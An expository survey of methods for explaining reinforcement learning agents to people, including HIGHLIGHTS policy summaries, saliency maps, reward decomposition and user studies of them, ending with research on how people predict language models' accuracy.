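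Random clips take less time to watch, but they mostly show whatever happens most often. Suppose a recording of a self-driving car has 10,000 steps, and a pedestrian runs into the road at one of them. Five random clips of 40 steps cover 200 steps, so viewers have a 2 per cent chance of seeing how the car reacts.

A policy summary is a short selection of an agent's behaviour, chosen to convey how it acts in general. Saulières lists summaries among four ways of explaining a whole policy. The others are policies in a readable form such as rules, readable descriptions of the agent's situations and actions, and visual tools for analysing it. Summaries are the closest of these to watching the agent. Viewers still see only behaviour, so they cannot learn anything that behaviour alone does not determine, but a good selection may teach them more in the few minutes they have.

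### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that selects clips using the agent's own Q-values. It scores every situation s by its importance:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

One way to choose moments is by the gap between the values the agent assigns to its best and worst available actions. The gap is large when a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward.

Amir and Amir tried the program on a version of Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating a larger "power pellet" lets the player eat ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. Here are three situations from such a game, with invented Q-values:

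| Situation | Q-values of the possible moves | I(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty passage with pellets on both sides | left 510, right 500 | 10 |
| Junction with a ghost close by on the right | left 700, up 450, right 60 | 640 |
| Passage with a ghost closing in from each end | left 40, right 35 | 5 |

In the study, the program ran each agent through 50 simulated games, scored every situation as it came up, and kept at most five clips for the summary. Once it had five, a new situation replaced the lowest-scoring one only if it scored higher. If the lowest score in the summary were 300, the junction would get in and the two passages would not.

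Viewers would learn little from a single frame of a ghost beside Pac-Man, so each 40-step clip shows the important situation, the 29 steps before it and the ten after. Once the program has chosen a situation, it selects no others for the next 50 steps, which keeps the clips from overlapping. It can therefore miss a more important situation during those steps, unless the current clip includes it.

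The five highest scores may all come from similar situations, such as a ghost approaching at a junction. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation only with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new score is higher. A chance to eat a ghost could then stay in the summary with a score of 250, even if the program kept finding junctions that score 600, because the variant would compare each new junction with a junction already there. The variant needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between the lists of numbers the program uses to describe two situations.

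### Moments the score misses

The passage with two ghosts has the lowest score in the table, below even the empty passage. Pac-Man is about to lose whichever way it goes, so the choice makes almost no difference. A person judging the agent would probably want to know that it gets itself trapped.

The summary may leave out the earlier wrong turn that led into the trap. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would take such a turn only if it had no better option or had not learned that the turn was bad, and in both cases the score may be low.

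This also means the program can overlook a danger the agent has not learned to recognise. Suppose an agent with little training reaches the same junction and values left at 420, up at 410 and right at 400. The importance is now 20 instead of 640, although the ghost is just as close. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if at least one of them had learned about the danger.

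They also note that the score depends on which actions are available. A car on a motorway can nearly always steer into the crash barrier, so the gap between its best and worst actions is nearly always large, even when nothing interesting is happening.

### Choosing the better player

In the first test of HIGHLIGHTS with people, Amir and Amir recruited 40 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare three Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. Everyone made these comparisons with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips of the recording, which is roughly what a person would see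 by watching until time ran out.

The odds of a correct choice (correct choices divided by wrong ones) were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If people were right 60 per cent of the time with random clips, for example, they would be right 78 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the agent trained for 400 games with the one trained for 2,000. People found the agents trained for 200 and 400 games hard to tell apart with any summary, and they could tell the best agent from the worst with random clips alone.

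The opening clips were especially misleading about the best and worst agents, even though this pair differed most in skill. Participants often called the best agent's moves risky. Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game, which viewers saw as a sign that it would soon lose.

A second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with the variant that adds diversity. The variant raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold for the hardest pair of agents, but made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost, so a summary based on the agent's own values can include failures.

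People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose better between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games when they saw HIGHLIGHTS than when they saw random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir attribute this to viewers of a short summary not knowing what it leaves out. They also found that people sometimes based their choice on a single event, and recommended telling viewers how likely each situation is. A clip of Pac-Man getting caught looks the same whether this happens in every game or in one game in fifty.

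These experiments compared agents that had learned the same way for different lengths of time. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that HIGHLIGHTS summaries may look alike even when the agents differ greatly in ability, because two agents can act the same way in the most important situations. Both might escape every ghost, for example, while one wastes most of its time between escapes. The paper instead compares two agents using a summary built from their disagreements. HIGHLIGHTS nevertheless became a standard benchmark for video summaries, and later researchers combined its clips with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affected the agent's choice.

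### Other signs that a moment matters

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) selected "critical states", in which one action is worth much more than the others. The motorway situation would not be critical, despite its high HIGHLIGHTS score, because most small movements of the steering wheel are about equally good and only a few are terrible. But this method also relies on values the agent has learned, so it will miss dangers the agent does not recognise.

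*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a user study by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues using the video game Pong. People saw the critical states of two agents, one trained much more than the other. They then said whether they trusted each agent and whether they would take control from it in a series of further situations. Seeing the critical states led people to place an appropriate level of trust in each agent. Deciding when to take over is closer to what the user of a real system has to do than choosing between two players.

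Sequeira and Gervasio wanted viewers to learn an agent's weaknesses as well as its overall ability. Their program searches the agent's history for several kinds of notable moment, which they call interestingness elements. It uses how often the agent has met a situation, how consistently it acted there and how the values change from one situation to the next. It also picks out whole sequences. Suppose an agent has reached two junctions 100 times each, turning left 98 times at one and 52 times at the other. The program can mark the second junction as a point of uncertainty. HIGHLIGHTS would probably skip it, because an agent that goes either way is likely to have similar Q-values for both turns.

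In an online study, participants watched video summaries of agents playing a game. The researchers gave the agents different goals and perceptual abilities, so that each had its own strengths and weaknesses. Clips of only good moments or only bad ones gave people false expectations of how well an agent would perform. Clips of both frequent and rare situations gave them a correct idea of its general ability. Short sequences in which the agent overcame a difficulty and reached its goal conveyed its strategy. No single type of clip conveyed every characteristic of an agent.

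The result about good moments is relevant to HIGHLIGHTS because Sequeira and Gervasio describe its clips as representative of an agent's best performance. If they are right, a viewer could rank two agents correctly and still overestimate both.

### Teaching a viewer what the agent is after

While all these methods select moments for something special about the moment itself, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) chose examples by what a viewer would infer from them. They assumed that people infer an agent's reward from what it does, much as viewers in Baker and colleagues' study inferred where a dot was going. Their program selected the examples that would make such a viewer most likely to infer the correct reward. With the coin and the exit, it would choose a film in which the two are far apart.

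This works only if viewers reason as the program assumes. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared that assumption with a simpler one, that viewers ignore the agent's goals and expect it to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. Engineers call this imitation learning when a machine does it.

Lage and colleagues built summaries for both kinds of viewer and first tested them on simulated viewers. They then asked 147 people on Mechanical Turk to study one summary and predict nine of the agent's actions in situations the summary did not include. This task, called forward simulation, demands more than choosing the better player. Someone can prefer one Pac-Man agent after seeing the other get caught, but to predict an agent's next move they have to generalise from the clips to a new situation.

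In one task, the agent chose among four combinations of two drugs for a simulated HIV patient, based on six measurements. The researchers changed the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that participants could not use medical knowledge. In the other, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and each colour had its own reward or penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the test questions.

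| Task and viewer | Summary built for imitation | Summary built for inferring rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment: simulated imitator | 67 | 33 |
| Treatment: simulated reward-inferrer | 33 | 78 |
| Treatment: people (chance 25) | 45 | 33 |
| Grid: simulated imitator | 78 | 11 |
| Grid: simulated reward-inferrer | 22 | 100 |
| Grid: people (chance 20) | 38 | 37 |

The wrong summary could make simulated viewers do worse than guessing, but it affected people less. In the treatment task, 78 per cent of participants described comparing new cases with similar ones in the summary, and only one described working out what the agent was trying to do. As expected, participants did better with the summary built for imitation. In the grid, 27 per cent described inferring a goal, 15 per cent described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. Neither summary was better overall.

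The 20 people who described inferring a goal in the grid got 66 per cent of the predictions right, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described imitation. The method of reasoning may not have caused the difference. Participants described their method only after making their predictions, and someone who had worked out which colour the agent was heading for could both answer correctly and explain the answer well.

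Viewers also paid attention to different features from those the program used. Some thought the agent wanted to reach the middle of the screen, although they had been told it used only the tile colours. A summary can therefore fail even when it is built for the right method of reasoning, because viewers may apply that method to the wrong features.

The test questions probably exaggerate the effect of a mismatch, because the researchers selected questions on which the two summaries produced very different predictions. In the treatment task, a simulated imitator's accuracy on these questions fell from 67 to 33 per cent when it had the wrong summary, but its accuracy across all situations outside the summary fell only from 89 to 76 per cent.

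Even with the better summary, people predicted fewer than half the actions correctly. Nobody made predictions without a summary, so chance is the only comparison. On these figures, summaries help people predict actions a little. The evidence that they help people rank agents is much stronger.

People also used different methods within the same task, which suggests adapting the examples to each viewer. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose one way to do so in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Their program estimates which rewards the viewer currently considers possible. It then favours actions that are likely under the true reward but unlikely under those candidates, scoring each action by its probability under the true reward divided by its average probability under the candidates. Suppose an agent would turn left with probability 0.9 under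 the true reward, and with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 under three candidates. The candidates average 0.4, so the turn scores 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. An action that is equally likely under all these rewards scores 1, because seeing it would not help the viewer tell them apart.

The researchers report that this improved on baseline methods in simulation, but they had not yet tested it with people. It still assumes that viewers infer rewards, and almost nobody in Lage and colleagues' treatment task described doing so.

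### Words in place of clips

People watching video have to find the patterns in an agent's behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to look for them instead. The program applies fixed rules to turn everything the agent observes and does over 50 attempts at a task into text. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, then reads this record and summarises the agent's behaviour. The program generates ten summaries and uses one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

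Language models sometimes make things up, so the researchers compared the summaries with observations by six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning. Each student watched about two minutes of video per agent. The summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points on average, with half credit for partial matches. By the same scoring, the students agreed with 82 per cent of the points in the summaries. All six rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls. Two minutes of video isn't enough to confirm or refute every claim about 50 attempts, so these figures measure agreement better than accuracy.

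Admoni and colleagues recruited people online for the user study and analysed answers from 192 participants. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One agent could see everything in front of it, another could see only a three-by-three area, and a third acted at random. Participants watched one agent for two minutes, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of its behaviour. About three-quarters thought the text was better for understanding the agent, and the text received higher ratings than the video on every scale.

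Participants then answered three questions. In each, they received a written or video summary of an agent and picked that agent from three clips of about 20 seconds each. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds on any question, and the small differences did not all favour the same one. People with the written summary were more confident about the short-sighted agent.

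This result shows that a strong preference for a summary is poor evidence that people learn more from it. It doesn't prove that text and video are equally good, since three questions could easily miss a modest difference. Identifying agents is also easier than predicting their behaviour in one respect, because a viewer can do it by noticing something that separates the three agents, such as one wandering aimlessly, without knowing what any of them would do next.

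Some participants liked the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. The language model had only a record of observations, actions and accumulated reward, with no access to the agent's network, so any reason it gave was an inference from behaviour. One participant mistook the language model's description of the agent's behaviour, such as a rule to turn right at every wall, for code inside the agent.

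### Several agents at once

With a team of agents, viewers also need to know who does what, who helps whom and which tasks must come first. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) developed summaries that use a diagram of the tasks instead of video, for teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its own surroundings.

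Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps lift a beam, while robot 2 clears a path and then helps with the same beam. The program draws a box for each job, labelled with the robots that did it. It draws arrows from the fire and the path to the beam, because each robot did its jobs in that order. It draws no arrow between the fire and the path, because neither robot's record shows which came first. It then removes any arrow that a longer chain of arrows already implies.

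Participants in the user study saw this information as a table of robots and jobs with a list of ordering rules. It covered the three most common plans from 100 runs and how often each occurred. For comparison, the researchers adapted a method for single agents, which produced a separate flowchart for each robot. With nine robots and seven jobs, the researchers' own diagrams had eight boxes on average, compared with 534 for all the flowcharts combined.

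The 20 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and about 23 years old on average, used both methods. They answered questions about which robots could do a job, which were most likely to do it, and whether one job always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of six with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. They rated the two methods about the same, except that they found the new summaries slightly more complete. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because several questions concerned cooperation, which the flowcharts do not show directly. A careful reader could also find most of the answers in the new summaries, so the scores may reflect how readable the summaries are more than how well people could predict the team's behaviour in a new situation.

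A separate study with 21 people came closer to testing prediction. Participants read short answers to questions about when a team does a job, why it doesn't, or what it does next. For the "why not" questions, they saw a map on which the team had failed to do a job, were told which conditions were missing, and then predicted what would happen on a second map. They answered all three kinds of question more accurately when the explanations separated what must happen from what may happen. The comparison explanations included only what must happen, so they left out conditions that sometimes mattered.

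## Adding attention maps and reward predictions to the footage

A policy summary selects which moments viewers see but leaves the footage unchanged. Researchers have also tried adding information from inside the agent to the footage, such as colour over the parts of the screen that affected its choice, or bars showing the rewards it expects. In principle, viewers could then learn things they cannot learn from behaviour alone, such as whether two agents that play identically rely on different parts of the screen.

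### From a blurred patch to a map

The coloured overlay is a saliency map. People often call it an attention map, although a game-playing network typically receives the whole screen at once and does not look around it. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring the screen one small patch at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. They chose blurring because covering a patch with a grey square would add a colour and edges that were not there before. The score for each patch is

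S = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

Here u is the network's raw score for an action on the original screen, u′ is its score for the same action on the blurred screen, and the sum is over all actions. Patches with a higher S appear brighter on the map.

Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man gives "left" a score of 2 and "right" a score of 1. Blurring a ghost changes the scores to 1 and 2, so S = ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Blurring a cherry changes them to 3 and 0, which also gives S = 1. The ghost and the cherry are equally bright on the map, but without the ghost the agent would go right, and without the cherry it would prefer left more strongly. The map shows where the information was, but not which action it favoured or why. A viewer who sees a bright ghost still has to guess whether the agent is fleeing it or chasing it.

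A map can mislead experts too. Greydanus and colleagues' agents had a memory of earlier frames, but their method blurred only the current one. In Pong, the map was bright around the agent's paddle and dark around the approaching ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beat its predictable opponent. They may be right, but an agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) proposed testing such conclusions by intervening. In Pong, one could move the ball and see whether the paddle still made the same moves.

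### Spotting a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues also built a test case where they knew what the saliency maps should reveal. They trained agents to imitate an expert program and added a few extra pixels at the top of the screen. For one set of agents, these pixels showed the expert's most likely move. For the control agents, the pixels were random, so the agents had to learn from the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed.

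They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The students watched the plain videos first, then the same videos with saliency maps, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy. With the plain videos, 11 chose the control agent, 15 chose the agent that used the hint, and five could not tell. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and eight chose the agent that used the hint. About two-thirds said that the latter relied mainly on the hint pixels.

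Everyone saw the plain videos first and no group watched them twice, so the study cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of a second viewing. The maps probably caused most of the change, because many students said they switched after seeing what the second agent relied on. But the planted hint is an unusually easy case. Nothing in the game happens in that part of the screen, so a bright patch there is suspicious on its location alone, and a viewer only needs to know where the agent got its information.

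### Splitting the expected reward

A Q-value combines everything an agent expects into one number. If a Pac-Man agent values left at 55 and right at 53, a viewer learns only that it slightly prefers left. Reward decomposition splits the number by type of reward:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Each Q_c is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a in situation s. The two moves might break down like this:

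| Expected reward from | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Eating pellets | 60 | 25 |
| Eating ghosts | 0 | 130 |
| Being caught | −5 | −102 |
| Total | 55 | 53 |

Moving left is safe and moderately profitable, while moving right is a gamble. If these were the only two moves, HIGHLIGHTS would give the situation an importance of just 2 and probably leave it out of a summary, even though the choice reveals a lot about how the agent weighs risk.

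The parts add up to the total only if they all assume the same future actions. If the pellet estimate assumed that the agent would go on to chase pellets, and the ghost estimate that it would chase ghosts, the sum would usually be too high, because the agent cannot do both. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, therefore trained their agent with a version of a rule called SARSA:

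Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′) − Q_c(s,a)]

This rule is like the one the corridor robot used, except that r_c is the reward of a single type and a′ is the action the agent takes next, instead of the best one available. The designers choose the types of reward, so the bars can show only the distinctions they thought of.

### Both displays in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars with 124 students who were not studying computer science and had never taken an AI course. About half were engineering students, and 97 had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games. The researchers built a simple real-time strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quarters of a map at each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

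The researchers assigned the students to four groups. Everyone saw the map, the agent's actions and the score. One group saw nothing else, the second also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars, and the fourth also saw both. The bars covered six types of reward for each possible attack. The saliency maps showed how much each bar depended on properties of the objects, such as their health or whether they were friends or enemies. At each of 14 decisions, students predicted the agent's target, then saw its action and their group's displays.

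At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers used these descriptions to score each student's mental model, or working idea of how a system operates. Four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, were worth 25 per cent each. Finer points added a little to the mark and errors took a little off. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on more than 80 per cent of the codes. One of them then coded the rest.

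Only the students who saw both displays scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about five times in a thousand). One reason may be that the displays taught different things. Of the 46 students who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen the saliency maps, but about half of all the students saw those maps, so seven or eight would be expected by chance.

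The groups were also small, at about 31 people each. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the benefit was significant (p = 0.012). In the same comparison for saliency maps, it was not significant (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the group that saw both displays, so they do not isolate the effect of either one. The researchers also did not report a test of both displays against reward bars alone, so the study shows that the combination helped but not that people need both.

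The scoring may have somewhat favoured students who saw the bars. The researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so a student could earn credit for "maximises its score" by repeating the label. But the bars also exposed an error in the agent's predictions. Eight students, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that even when the agent attacked enemies, it expected large penalties for harming its allies. During training, it had sometimes attacked allies at random while exploring, and SARSA had factored those attacks into its estimates. The trained agent seemed never to attack an ally if it had another choice, so nobody could have seen the error from the footage alone.

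Better descriptions did not consistently bring better predictions. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the students with no extra display predicted the target correctly. At three others, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. The answer to one of these three was simply to attack the enemy with the lowest health, but some students with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than guessing. Students with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups together.

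### Noticing a feature and predicting an output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured both what people noticed in saliency maps and what they could predict. Their network recognises objects in photographs, which makes the task simpler than with an agent because each output concerns one picture rather than a chain of actions. The 64 participants had a technical background, and the researchers did not control for experience with machine learning, so they may have had an advantage over non-experts.

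For each of 14 photographs, participants said which features they thought the network used and predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse. They saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results as examples. Half also saw saliency maps for those examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging.

The maps strongly affected what people noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, made up 84 per cent of the features people mentioned when they had maps and 55 per cent when they did not. The maps affected predictions much less. People predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time with maps and 55.1 per cent without. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. People were no more confident with the maps.

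A viewer who learns from the map that the network uses a horse's legs still can't predict what it will do when grass hides them, because the map doesn't show how much the network's score would fall or whether the head would make up for the loss. A map also can't mark influences that have no location, such as the brightness or contrast of the whole photograph. When the network misses a horse, the map is often nearly blank because there is little to highlight as evidence of one.

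Participants in all groups expected the network to be right in 67 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 43 per cent. When it made an error, they correctly predicted its output less than half the time. The researchers did not design the study to compare kinds of error, but the result gives little reason to think that such maps would warn people of a failure.

### Saliency maps on selected clips

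Anderson and colleagues chose which decisions to show people. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) studied both that choice and saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one rewarded with the ordinary game score, one with the score and an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost, and one only for power pellets. They recruited 133 people on Mechanical Turk, 19 of whom had taken an AI course or did AI research. Each person saw either random clips or a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary, with or without saliency maps.

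These maps came from a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's value for the chosen action and divides that value among the units that contributed to it. It repeats this backwards through the layers until each pixel has a share. Huber and colleagues used a version that follows only the largest contributions through some of the layers, so that the maps would highlight fewer things.

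Participants described each agent's strategy and chose the objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for relevant objects and losing them for irrelevant ones. They also picked the better player from each pair of agents.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for choosing objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
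| Better player chosen (%) | 54 | 65 | 70 | 71 |

Choosing better clips helped people more than adding saliency maps. Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did significantly better on both tasks than those who saw random clips. Adding maps did not significantly improve results on either task. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps scored lower at choosing objects, though the researchers tested only for improvement. Maps may have helped people choose the better player from random clips (p = 0.062) and describe strategies from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088), but both results could easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers made several comparisons.

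In their written descriptions, people who saw the attention maps were more likely to mention that the agent relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. All three agents did this, so noticing it could not help anyone tell their goals apart. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at identifying the goals, probably because the clips showed the agents pursuing them.

Some people also misread the maps. In pilot studies, several thought an agent was good when the colour spread over many parts of the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information. The agent had actually not yet learned which parts mattered. In the main study, most participants with maps did not mention them when explaining their answers, and some said the green highlighting was not useful. Moving maps may be harder to follow than still ones, which could partly explain why Greydanus and colleagues' students did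 well with a hint that stayed in one place.

### Checking that a map depends on the agent

People could also fail to learn from a saliency map because the map is wrong. A program that only outlined the objects on the screen would produce plausible pictures for any agent, including one that had learned nothing. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a map depends on what the network learned. As Huber and colleagues describe it, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. If the map does depend on what the network learned, it should look less and less like the original as more layers are replaced.

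Huber and colleagues ran this test on their own maps. The maps depended on the learned weights, but not enough on those in the last layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action. The maps were therefore largely the same whichever action they were supposed to explain. This may be another reason they helped so little, since a map that looks the same for "left" and "right" cannot show why the agent chose left.

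The results of such a test depend partly on how one measures similarity. Two maps may mark the same areas with opposite signs, so Huber and colleagues compared each map with both the new one and its inverse, an adjustment they took from Sixt and colleagues. Most of each map was blank, so one of their three measures showed high similarity even when the coloured parts differed. They defended their choice of method by noting that maps that do distinguish between actions often have other faults, such as being noisy or ignoring some of the network's layers.

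These replies qualify the criticism without removing it. A map that stays the same when the network changes explains that network poorly, but a map that changes may still mark the wrong things. Planting a hint tests this better because the researchers know what the map should show, though it covers only that one case.

### Naming the goal

After Huber and colleagues' disappointing results with saliency maps, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined summaries with reward bars instead. It reported significant benefits from both the summaries and the bars in two user studies. This fits the strategy game study, where the bars gave students the clearest insight into what the agent valued.

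In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 100 participants tried to name an agent's goal. They came from an online recruitment site and needed a secondary education but no particular knowledge of AI. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants saw four kinds of explanation, each for a single moment of a game.

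| Explanation | Correct goals (%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5 |

*Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced the method used to make the saliency maps and claimed, based partly on human studies in chess, that its maps were easier for people to interpret than earlier ones. In this study, people using the maps did no better than by guessing, and the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots. They may have assumed that an agent relies on the same parts of the screen as a person with that goal would.

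The reward forecast splits the expected total by time, whereas Anderson and colleagues' bars split it by type. The forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, whose goal people identified about half the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, people did little better than guessing. Separate bars for dots, ghosts and survival might have made those goals easier to distinguish, but the study did not test them.

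The video was the only explanation that worked reasonably well across all four goals, with accuracy from about 40 to 69 per cent. It was also the only one where people's accuracy rose steadily with their confidence. When people saw the description of the next action, their most confident answers were the least accurate.

These results are further evidence against relying on saliency maps to convey goals, but they do not show that adding a map to a video is useless. The map was a still image about one action, while the video showed a series of actions. People who watched the video could see whether the agent turned towards a ghost or away from it, which they would have to guess from a single map.

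## Predicting a language model from replies and steps already seen

Most people now watch learned systems by reading a chatbot's replies or the list of steps an agent prints as it works. An agent here is a language model that uses tools like a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task in several steps. These viewers guess what else a system can do from how it handled their own requests, rather than from clips someone selected for them. For example, someone who gets a good explanation of compound interest may then trust the same chatbot with a tax return.

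A language model's abilities may not go together as a person's do. An accountant who can explain compound interest can nearly always add up a column of figures, so it is sensible to infer the second ability from the first.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make such guesses the "human generalization function". It takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns the person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly. Measuring it is a limited form of forward simulation, because people predict whether the answer will be right but not what it will be.

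The researchers recruited English speakers through the website Prolific. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements.

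For most pairs picked at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to pick more of them. BERT's predictions suggest that people learn more from errors than from successes. The average predicted chance of a revised estimate was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Failure on an easy question makes people doubt the model they are judging more widely, whereas they infer little about a hard question from success on an easy one.

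Some of the guesses were badly wrong. People who saw a model answer an economics problem correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked three football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed another puzzle with almost the same wording.

In a smaller comparison, people judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy on the next question when the answers came from people, but this relationship was much less clear for language models. This fits the idea that people judge a model by rules that work for other people, though the comparison covered only two tasks and the human answers came from 15 people.

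### When mistakes are costly

Misjudging a model can matter more than the model's overall ability. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but a user may get more wrong answers from it. Suppose the user correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, but concludes that the second can do all mathematics. The user then asks the first model only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. If the user asks the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

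To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. They scored each pair of questions like this:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the person's estimated belief that it will answer correctly. α sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. With α = 1, a sensible person would use the model whenever they were at least 50 per cent sure it would be right. With α = 99, they would need to be at least 99 per cent sure. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest average the model could have reached, given which answers it got right.

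GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99 per cent threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

Because of the division, nearly all the weight at the 99 per cent threshold is on how much people trusted the wrong answers, and a model gains very little by giving fewer of them. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions wrong and another gets ten wrong, and people are 60 per cent confident about every question. The models score 0.46 and 0.58 at the 50 per cent threshold, but 0.40 and 0.42 at the 99 per cent threshold. GPT-4's low score therefore means that people would have been slightly more confident in it on the questions it got wrong, not that they would have received more wrong answers from it. One likely reason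 is that GPT-4 answered more of the first questions correctly, which raised people's confidence in everything that followed.

The eight models also scored close together at the highest threshold, from 0.379 to 0.392, and all of them are now old. The evidence about how people generalise will probably stay relevant longer than the ranking, although Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they get used to language models.

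### Judging the answer in front of you

Readers might do better if they see an explanation of the answer they are judging. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study measured the model's confidence using the probability it assigns to each possible answer, which chatbots do not normally display. The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

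In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half the time. People used to a more accurate chatbot would have overestimated these models even if they had read every explanation carefully.

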